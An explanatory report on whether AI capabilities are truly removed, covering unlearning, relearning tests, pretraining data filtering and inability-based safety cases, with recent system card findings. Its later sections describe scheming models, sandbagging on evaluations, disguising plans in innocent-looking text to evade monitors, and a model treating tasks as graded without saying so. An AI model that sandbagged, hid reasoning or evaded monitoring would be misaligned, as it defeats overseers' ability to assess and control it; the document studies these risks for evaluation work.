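When a model that was never taught the capability is available, researchers can compare its outputs with those of the treated model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether matching outputs would show that the capability was gone. They took a model that had the capability and trained it to copy the untaught model, which they called the "oracle".

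In one setting, the unwanted capability was Korean. The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens (pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and trained an oracle of the same design on only the English. In the other setting, the unwanted capability was multiplication and division. The capable model was trained on all four arithmetic operations and ordinary English text, while the oracle's training data had more English in place of multiplication and division.

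The capable model then practised giving the same probabilities as the oracle for each next token, both on the material it was meant to keep and on the material it was meant to lose. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ p(w) · log[p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the oracle's probability for token w, q(w) is the copying model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. The researchers also trained a blank network of the same design to copy the oracle. In both settings, D fell close to zero for both copies, so they behaved almost exactly like a model that had never seen the unwanted material.

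The researchers then trained the oracle and both copies on the unwanted material for 500 steps. They repeated this at several learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights, and compared each model's fastest relearning. The copy made from the capable model regained Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle. The copy made from a blank network learned at about the same rate as the oracle.

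Matching behaviour therefore doesn't show that two models have the same capabilities. The two copies gave nearly the same outputs but were made from different starting weights. Although its outputs gave no sign of it before retraining, the copy made from the capable model had presumably kept much of what it used for Korean or multiplication, and further training could bring this back into use.

This limits what researchers can learn from another common check, comparing a treated model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the unwanted material. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and a related method often make the forgotten answers less likely than they would be in a retrained model. On a benchmark of facts about invented authors, the outputs of models treated with these two methods had a divergence of 0.7 to 1.2 from the retrained model's,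 compared with about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the outputs the model would have had without the material. A large divergence shows that unlearning has not reproduced the behaviour of a model that was never taught the material, but the Korean and arithmetic experiments show that a capability can return quickly even when the divergence is near zero.

### Copying into a fresh or damaged network

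Based on the results from the copy made from a blank network, one remedy is to apply an ordinary unlearning method and then train a blank network to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. Because the new network learns only from those outputs, it should not acquire any ability they don't reveal.

Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods and then distilled the resulting models. The distilled models relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and some were about as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the initial unlearning had worked less well. In the arithmetic setting, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A method that makes the model's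 answers as uncertain as possible left it with 80% and 1.3%, and distillation helped more after this method than after RMU.

Training a blank network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains noise multiplied by 0.06. The damaged network then learns to copy the unlearned model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone once through the pretraining data.

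More damage slowed relearning but increased the computation needed for repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. For Korean, even a damage level (α) of 0.2 made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

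The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model that the researchers had not pretrained themselves. It slowed the relearning of weapons-related knowledge but reduced general knowledge scores by almost 5% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as it was originally pretrained on.

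### Why erased knowledge returns after unrelated training

An evaluator may not need to train a model on the forbidden material to bring a capability back. In the chess experiments, Marosi and Antal took models that had unlearned, through gradient ascent, how to reply to check. They resumed training on games that still included checks, but switched off the training signal for the replies. Within 12 steps, legal escapes from check received 81% to 91% of the probability that the models split between escapes and moves that left the king in danger. In models that had never been taught the replies, that share changed by less than 3 percentage points.

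Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied this effect in two-layer networks that learned to recognise logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The networks were small enough that the researchers could see in the weights which neurons detected which clause. They erased one clause and then retrained the network either on that clause or only on the others. They counted the erased clause as recovered when the network detected at least 80% of the cases that satisfied it.

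| Method of erasure | Passes through the data needed, retraining on the erased clause | Passes needed, retraining only on other clauses | Weights that encoded the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37, though 54% of runs had not recovered after 60 | Almost unchanged |
| Subtracting a "task vector" | 10 | 14, though 17% of runs had not recovered after 60 | Almost unchanged |
| Distillation into a new network | 17 | No recovery in 60 | Unrelated to the original |

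To make a task vector, researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to strengthen the target knowledge and record how its weights change. Subtracting that change from the original model's weights should weaken the knowledge.

Erasure might have left the weights so close to their old values that any small disturbance, including unrelated training, would restore the clause. To test this, the researchers measured how much of each neuron's later movement lay along the line of the change that erasure had made. In networks erased with task vectors and retrained on unrelated clauses, the average share was at least 0.96, whereas movement in random directions would give an average of about 0.42 for a clause of four variables. The unrelated training was reversing the change that erasure had made to the weights, probably because the clauses shared features and restoring those features helped with all of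 them. These networks are far simpler than language models, but the result fits what happened in the chess models.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied which kinds of harmless text bring back erased answers when a language model is trained on them. Earlier research had suggested that text on the same topic works best, but they found that it had compared texts after unequal numbers of training steps. With equal numbers of steps, same-topic text lost most of its advantage. In one test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

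Their own explanation was that training on sentences with a similar form brings back forgotten information. They took a model that had learned about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and then tried to recover those ten authors' full names with two kinds of harmless training. One used other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test questions. Training on the similarly worded questions consistently recovered more of the forgotten names. In one case, after the model had unlearned the authors through 50 steps of gradient ascent, this training restored the names within a few updates, while training on other facts about the same authors restored none.

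The reason seems to be that unlearning had mostly suppressed the wording the answers shared. Each answer began with something like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning made those words much less likely but affected the name itself less. Training on similar sentences restored the opening, and the model then produced the name again. When Yoon and colleagues rephrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the model had to suppress the names directly. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the names did not come back. But the model had learned these facts through fine-tuning, which may make them easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining.

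The form of the retraining material therefore matters as well as its subject. An evaluator who tried to recover the names using only biographies of the ten authors could have wrongly concluded that the names were gone.

Another possible reason why knowledge returns is that unlearning methods edit the wrong parts of the model. Most change the layers that process text and ignore the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, describe a method called EMBER that edits the embeddings too. It treats the embedding e_t of each token t as a sum of features that it shares with other tokens, then subtracts those that belong to the unwanted concept:

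e_t ← e_t − δ·Σ Y_{i,t}·z_i

The sum covers only the unwanted features, z_i. Y_{i,t} is how much of each feature the token contains, and δ sets the strength of the edit. For example, "Harry" may share a feature with "Hogwarts" and "wand". After an edit of this kind, combined with changes to other layers, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry but did not recognise a question about Harry Potter.

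The researchers erased 18 concepts, one at a time, from two models. After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 84% on four-option questions. After RMU and relearning, it scored 70%, but only 47% if the researchers had also edited the embeddings. With another method, CRISP, editing the embeddings lowered the score after relearning from 76% to 52%. The lowest score, 35%, came from combining EMBER with a related method for the other layers.

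Guessing gives 25%, so a score of 35% shows little of the knowledge. But Suslik and colleagues compare their models with other treated models and with the original, and these comparisons don't show how a model that had never heard of Harry Potter would score after reading the same paragraphs. If that model would also score 35%, the treated model had no advantage left, but if it would score 26%, some knowledge probably survived.

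### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Developers can avoid having to remove a capability by keeping the relevant material out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A second version used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

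The filtered models did much worse on the weapons-related biology questions, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subjects. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of those safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models' weapons-related knowledge.

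Filtering has to catch short passages as well as whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They filtered medical content out of pretraining token by token for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7000 of the computation. When they filtered by document instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size.

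Such figures measure how far behind a filtered model is, not how much training it needs to catch up. Marosi and Antal note that further training brought Rathi and Radford's models back to the unfiltered level with less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, and that this share fell as models got larger. Their own experiments suggest that larger or better-trained models gain more from seeing the filtered examples, so withholding those examples leaves them further behind. But they also bring more general knowledge to the examples once they get them, which may explain why the share fell.

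Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report even faster recovery in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about one billion parameters. After pretraining on roughly 20 billion tokens, the model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. This is hard to reconcile with a model that has not recovered the capability after 300 million tokens.

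The tests may explain part of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical text, which can improve a lot once the model learns the usual vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialised questions that require particular facts. The amount of training matters too, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.055% of what O'Brien and colleagues' models saw in pretraining. Marosi and Antal gave much more additional training to a model of similar size, after filtering most text about the programming language Rust from its original training data. At first, 18% of its Rust programs compiled, against 45% for an unfiltered model. After more training on unfiltered text, equal to 13% of its original training, the figures were 37% and 41%.

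O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker, and their runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think good training data might be harder to get than computing power. Even the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtered models can also use information they don't already know if it is in the prompt. They did well on weapons-related questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Giving a model a search tool could have the same effect. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, made the filtered models much worse at using such passages. But no combination of safeguards held up when the models were both trained further and given a helpful passage.

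### Fast relearning from related knowledge

The speed at which filtered models catch up raises an objection to relearning tests. A treated model might relearn quickly because it has kept related knowledge, even though the capability itself is gone. For example, a model that has lost everything it knew about one virus still knows how viruses work in general, which would help it relearn what it lost.

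Related knowledge can give a model much of a skill it was never trained on. Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on games in which no check ever occurred. At the first check in a game they had not seen, these models' top choice among the legal replies matched the player's actual move 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. The models trained without checks still gave a lot of probability to illegal moves, but they had learned much of what makes a good reply.

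The researchers invented a control task to test whether untaught models were quick to learn anything. They scrambled the correct replies to check by a fixed rule, so that each correct move became a different move. The scrambled task was almost exactly as hard for a blank network to learn as the real one, but chess models without training on check needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled task. A model with 7 billion parameters that had not practised naming the capitals of countries needed 12 times as much data to learn a scrambled list of capitals as to learn the true list. So a large part of these models' speed on the real tasks came from related knowledge.

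The comparison with an untaught model is meant to account for this. If both models have the same knowledge of how viruses work, that knowledge speeds up both of them, and r stays close to 1. Only an advantage over the untaught model is evidence that something survived in the treated one. The scrambled task can't replace the untaught model, because a surviving capability and related knowledge would both make the real task easier than the scrambled one.

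The objection is stronger when the untaught model also lacks some of the related knowledge. A filter that removes medical documents will probably remove some useful biology too. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, filtering also made models somewhat worse at biology questions. If a treated model had kept that biology, it could relearn medicine faster than the filtered model without having kept any medicine. Similarly, a model that once practised multiplication may have become better with numbers in general, and unlearning multiplication might not undo that.

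An evaluator can reduce this problem by testing both models on related subjects and choosing an untaught model that does about as well on them as the other. Marosi and Antal did something similar by comparing models that were equally good at predicting everything except the withheld skill. For facts, she can follow Deeb and Roger and choose ones that related knowledge wouldn't reveal, such as a particular stranger's birthday.

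### What relearning tests can miss

As with other tests of capability, a failure to recover the capability is inconclusive. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact might be hidden separately, so that restoring some would not restore the others. To try to create a difficult case of this kind, they taught a model invented birth years while changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them while changing only the second half. Its accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birth years but was still 82% on the others. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83%, which is encouraging, but other ways of hiding facts might be harder to undo.

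A developer can also make a model slow to learn. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained a model on their filtered medical data, periodically applying gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. That model needed 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers, about 20 times as many as the model trained with filtering alone, so r is about 20. The model can hardly have less medical knowledge than one that never learned from those documents, so the extra tokens must partly reflect how hard the model is to train.

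A high r measured with one retraining method may not hold for another. Deeb and Roger tested a model whose developers had tried to make it resist fine-tuning, and recovered the knowledge after trying many learning rates and training lengths. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, restored forgotten names faster than retraining the whole model did. To estimate the least training needed for relearning, an evaluator has to try several methods on both the treated and untaught models and use the smallest amount found for each.

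Some ways of restoring a capability involve no retraining. Certain models start with the same table of numbers for reading tokens and for choosing output tokens. Suslik and colleagues edit only the reading table, and they warn that someone with the weights could copy the untouched output table over it. That would take no training data, and a test that counted training steps would not detect it. A relearning test also would not measure what a model can do with a textbook in its prompt.

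The hardest practical problem is finding an untaught model to compare with the largest systems, since a developer is unlikely to pretrain one twice just for a test. A smaller untaught model is cheaper, but the comparison may be misleading. In Marosi and Antal's experiments, an untaught model needed only a share of the training that a blank network needed, and that share roughly halved with each tenfold increase in size, even between models that were otherwise equally close to having the skill. An estimate of C_untaught for a large model based on a much smaller one would therefore probably be too high. The ratio r would then be too low, and a capability that was really gone could look merely suppressed.

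## Why a safety argument from inability needs the stronger claim

Developers usually want to know whether a capability is gone so they can argue that a model is safe to release. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation make this kind of case in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) outline one for AI, in which the developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe while the system is in use is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%.

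"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts the arguments a developer could use into four types, and compares the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. The system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if the developer published its weights and lifted every restriction. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. Restrictions such as monitoring stop a system that might otherwise cause harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond but doesn't steal. Similarly, the system might be able to cause harm but reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, someone credible vouches that the diamond is safe. For AI, that would be an AI adviser whose judgement is at least as good as that of human decision-makers.

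Inability arguments concern capability and trustworthiness arguments concern propensity, so they need different evidence. If a model has refused 10,000 dangerous requests, that begins to support a trustworthiness argument but does not support an inability argument. For the trustworthiness argument, Clymer and colleagues would also ask whether the model will keep refusing once users have collectively searched harder for jailbreaks than the evaluators did, and about inputs too rare to turn up in testing.

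Inability arguments are attractive because the developer can assume that the model and its users will do their worst, instead of having to predict how they will behave. Clymer and colleagues think these arguments can be very strong and that developers can already make them, but expect them to stop working as AI systems improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities that developers need to rule out, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet.

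### "Does not" and "cannot"

A developer whose model scores low on a dangerous task can make a weak claim or a strong one. Let s(c) be the model's score under conditions c, which include the prompt, the tools and any fine-tuning, and let T be the score at which the model would become dangerous. The weak claim, that the model *does not* reach the danger level, is

s(c) < T for every c that evaluators have tried

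The strong claim, that it *cannot*, is

s(c) < T for every c that the threat model allows

A safety argument from inability needs the stronger claim because attackers choose the conditions under which they use the model, and they will look for conditions that let them succeed. The threat model specifies who might cause the harm, and what access to the model and what resources they would have.

When evaluators test under conditions that the threat model allows, their best score is only a lower bound on what an attacker could get. The argument needs an upper bound, U, that is below T.

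Suppose the danger threshold is 50% on a set of questions about developing biological weapons, one of the sample tests that Clymer and colleagues give, and the best score so far is 20%. The 30-point gap may overstate the safety margin, because 20% is only a lower bound on what the model can score. The developer looks at how far improved prompts, tools and fine-tuning have raised the scores of similar models after their first tests, and estimates that they could add up to 25 points here. This makes U 45% and leaves a margin of 5 points. The argument depends on the 25-point estimate as much as on the test. If 25 points was only the average gain for earlier models, many of them must have gained more, and the developer needs a higher figure.

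Refusals can invalidate this calculation. Suppose the model answered 20 of 100 test questions correctly, answered 40 wrongly and refused 40, and the scoring program counted the refusals as failures. The model was right on a third of the questions it attempted. If it would do equally well on the ones it refused, its score without refusals would be about 33%, and adding 25 points brings U to 58%, over the threshold. The developer can't assume the 25 points also cover refusals, because it estimated them from models that were trying to answer. Even six refusals would be enough to put U over the threshold if the model knew all six answers, since 26% plus 25 points is 51%.

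A developer can better estimate the margin by also testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that scores zero on a full cyberattack might be one step short of succeeding or unable to complete the first step. If it also fails at much simpler tasks, such as finding an obvious flaw in a short program, it is probably far from being able to carry out the attack. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a model from 2019, as an example of a system so weak that later improvements in how people use it are unlikely to make it catastrophic.

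Evaluators can also give themselves more access than the attackers will have. For example, the threat model may cover only people using a chat window. If evaluators fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and it still scores low, those attackers would have to get better results with prompts alone than the evaluators got with fine-tuning. That could happen if the fine-tuning went badly, but it is less likely. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that the model fails even after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task.

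### Where "can" and "will" enter the risk

The hardest models to elicit may be those that have a reason to hide what they can do. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider models that scheme, which means that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They write the probability that a scheming model causes an unacceptable outcome as a product:

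P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(harm, given that it will scheme)

For example, probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5% would give a result of 0.1%. Balesni and colleagues think any numbers developers could supply today would probably be badly calibrated, and they use the formula mainly to show what each argument contributes.

| Factor | Argument that it is small | Main evidence |
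|---|---|---|
| P(can scheme) | Scheming inability | The model fails tests of the reasoning it would need to scheme |
| P(will scheme, given that it can) | Alignment | The model doesn't misbehave in tests that tempt it to, or its training lacked features that have led to scheming before |
| P(harm, given that it will scheme) | Harm inability | The model fails tests of sabotage, hacking and self-replication, even without restrictions |
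| P(harm, given that it will scheme) | Harm control | The restrictions hold when a red team tries to get round them |

Balesni and colleagues use alignment only as a supporting argument, because they think alignment science is too immature for a safety case to depend on.

A developer who treats "does not" as "cannot" can count the same evidence twice in the formula. Suppose a model never schemes in testing. It may have been unable to scheme or not inclined to, so the result is evidence about the first two factors combined. If the developer uses it to set P(can scheme) at 10%, and then again to set P(will scheme, given that it can) at 10%, the two multiply to 1%. If the model can in fact scheme and has a 10% chance of doing so, the right figure is 10%.

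Scheming inability also doesn't rule out harm that someone else plans. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person could fine-tune a model to insert vulnerabilities into important software, even if the model could never have come up with the plan itself. A developer who relies on the first factor alone therefore also has to show that nobody will modify the model in this way.

### What an inability argument assumes

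Both inability arguments in the table rely on tests of capability. Balesni and colleagues describe a procedure in which evaluators start from a dangerous outcome, list the capabilities that could lead to it and how these depend on one another, design and run tasks to measure each capability, and combine the results into a score. The paper also sets out what must be true for a low score to show that the model is incapable.

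The list of capabilities has to be complete, or the model might cause the harm in a way that nobody tested. The tasks have to cover everything on the list, unless evaluators have good reason to think a model that fails the existing tasks would also fail the missing ones. The tasks have to be realistic enough for scores to predict what would happen in use, which is difficult for work that takes weeks or involves other people. Elicitation has to bring out close to the model's best performance, or evaluators have to know how far short the results fall.

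These assumptions can fail separately. The example with the 50% threshold allowed 25 points for poor elicitation. No such allowance helps if the questions test textbook knowledge but the attack depends on laboratory skill, or if the danger is that the model can persuade a laboratory to send materials to a stranger.

Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the current gold standard for elicitation, but list several ways it could miss a capability. The model may be able to do the task by a different method from the one in the demonstrations. The training may fail, or the examples may be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced model might also deliberately resist the training. Clymer and colleagues consider failed reinforcement learning weaker evidence of inability, because reinforcement learning rewards successes that the model happens to produce and doesn't directly encourage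 it to search for them intelligently.

Clymer and colleagues add two assumptions about what happens after the tests. The model has to remain incapable as it learns from use or as people modify it. The red team also has to be about as good as the attackers, and the AI system itself, at finding ways to cause harm. It won't find every way, so the developer has to estimate who the attackers are, how much they can spend and how motivated they are. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that institutions review a "risk case", the argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, which would give someone other than the developer a reason to look for what the tests missed.

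### Ruling out sandbagging

Sufficient elicitation includes showing that the model isn't sandbagging. This matters most for the third factor, the probability of harm given that the model will scheme, because a scheming model may also hide its abilities in the tests meant to show it is harmless. Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging.

One way to rule out sandbagging is to argue that the model can't do it, because it fails tests of the reasoning it would need. This is another inability argument, and it becomes circular if the developer uses it to defend those same tests. The claim that the model is too poor a schemer to fake a low score on a scheming test would then rest on that low score.

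Another approach is to monitor the model for signs that it intends to underperform. How well this works depends on where the model reasons. If it can plan only by writing its thoughts in plain language, a monitor can read them. If it can disguise the plan in text that looks innocent, monitoring is much less reliable. If it can plan entirely in its internal activity, Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that a convincing monitoring argument would be impossible with the methods then available, though they hoped that probes of that activity might eventually help.

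The remaining option is to prevent sandbagging, mainly by fine-tuning the model on examples of the best possible performance. Ideally, the training tasks come from the same distribution as the test tasks. A model that does well on the training tasks would then find it hard to fail the test tasks, because it couldn't tell them apart. This worked on the sandbagging models in the auditing game, but those models weren't pursuing a goal that gave them a reason to resist.

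Training and testing are easy to match for multiple-choice questions but diverge on longer tasks. By its tenth step, a model is working from nine steps of its own, which will differ from those in the demonstrations. A capable model might notice the difference and start underperforming again. Even good demonstrations can fail if they don't suit the model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by writing simulations. If every demonstration uses a mathematical derivation instead, fine-tuning will steer the model away from simulations, and its score will understate what it can do.

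They also propose testing a series of models at small, regular steps in general capability. If larger models usually do better on a dangerous task but one does worse than its predecessor, evaluators have a reason to investigate. This wouldn't help if the ability to sandbag appeared suddenly, between one step and the next.

### An inability argument for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible structure for a complete safety argument from inability. The top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the paper divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check.

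They start with "risk models", each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They advise developers to evaluate at least the easiest ways of causing harm, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with anything harder.

The claim then becomes that the model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. Evaluators test this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. One set of challenges tests finding vulnerabilities and the other exploiting them. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how well people do without the model. Suppose non-experts with only a web search solve 4 of 40 challenges and apprentices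 solve 14. For the claim to hold, a non-expert with the model must solve fewer than 14, even under the best conditions the evaluators can find.

Those conditions should include testing the model as an agent as well as in chat, as Goemans and colleagues recommend, because someone with a little technical skill could get more from the model by building an agent around it than by chatting with it. They also recommend matching the effort put into elicitation to the attacker's sophistication. Limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, but for sophisticated ones, evaluators should add tools, fine-tune the model, and keep revising the prompts and software until the model no longer makes avoidable mistakes and further work brings little improvement.

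The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. A government might fine-tune the model on its own secret collection of vulnerabilities, which would be better training data than the evaluators have. People who discover better ways to use a model may keep them secret. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest a more cautious threshold to guard against the first two. In the earlier example, lowering T from 50% to 40% would turn the 5-point margin into a 5-point shortfall.

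One part of the template relies on the developer's promises rather than on the model's inability. Evaluators can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so the developer promises to monitor how people use the system, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might come too quickly for this to work, and that a company would have strong reasons not to shut down a product. If the developer has published the weights, it can't take the system offline.

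### How developers look for the worst case

Developers now commonly test a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals were lowering scores in expert red teaming, in trials of how much the model helps people, and in automated tests related to known biological weapons. Anthropic therefore took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

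Testing a helpful-only model deals with the 40 refusals in the earlier example but has other problems. The model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. It also wasn't the model Anthropic released. Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses experts found in it, such as poor judgement about scientific plans, were worse than in the final version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the result. A developer who wants an upper bound on capability would prefer a test model that is more capable than the released one.

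Anthropic also had a grader model check for sandbagging in 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version's biological and chemical weapons tests and 300 from Mythos 5.1's cyber tests. It rated none of them higher than 1 out of 10. This is a version of the monitoring that Balesni and colleagues proposed, and it has the limit they described, because the grader could see only what the tested model wrote. Like earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.1 sometimes treats a task as graded without writing that down. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words indicated that an early snapshot was treating a long emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise well before its visible reasoning mentioned the possibility.

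A developer who publishes a model's weights has to assume that someone will fine-tune it for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried this on the open-weight model gpt-oss before the company released it in 2025. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do beyond what other open-weight models allowed.

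This comes closer to testing the strong claim than most evaluations do, since the researchers did what a well-equipped attacker would do. But the result is only the best that one team found in 2025, and people can keep fine-tuning the same weights for years with better data and newer methods. Research from 2026 also finds that training can make models resist attempts to bring out their capabilities through reinforcement learning.

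### Where the claims stand in late 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

Anthropic no longer argues that its models are unable to cross the CB-1 threshold. It says it is hard to be fully confident that any model crosses it, but it treats its recent models as though they do and adds safeguards, because their scores leave no margin for an argument from inability. On a test of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as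 notable.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, on the grounds that it differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and has several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

The evidence for Mythos 5.1 came largely from experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with its help. They rated its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Biologists gave it a median of 2. One chemist gave it 0, two others rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The reviewers found that it had few original ideas, was too optimistic about its plans and sometimes misreported earlier research. Anthropic says that better prompts and software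 reduced these problems somewhat, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort".

Another exercise was less reassuring. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had to develop ways to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease and three didn't. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This was defensive work on a plant disease, so it doesn't show that a team could replace the experts needed to build a weapon. But making up for missing expertise is the kind of substitution that CB-2 describes.

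These results are good evidence that the people who took part didn't get world-class help from the model, but weaker evidence that a well-funded team with months to work couldn't. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with a lot of practice. Its published reasoning doesn't include an estimate of how much more help a better-prepared team might get, like the 25 points in the earlier example. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, also notes how much the decision depends on labour-intensive human evaluations.

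For Mythos 5.2, the equivalent tests included planning exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). No team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion, and he doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in advance. Unless Anthropic states T, nobody outside the company can check whether the results are below it.

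A developer can also change the threshold. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had rewritten CB-2, which had covered models that could significantly help people develop new weapons and now covers only those that can replace scarce experts. He points out that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and assumes that a lack of experts is the only obstacle that matters. A narrower threshold may be easier to test, but a model can then fall below it without being any less capable.

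The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how Anthropic responded when it was no longer sure that a model lacked a dangerous capability. Anthropic sells the model to the public as Fable and to vetted organisations as Mythos, which has looser safeguards. It judged that Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains. The latest versions are also two forms of one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

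Public access to Fable is therefore safe only if the safeguards work and are always turned on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters didn't run on conversations with its contractors for eleven months ending in April 2026. The lapse wouldn't have mattered if the models had been unable to help make such weapons.

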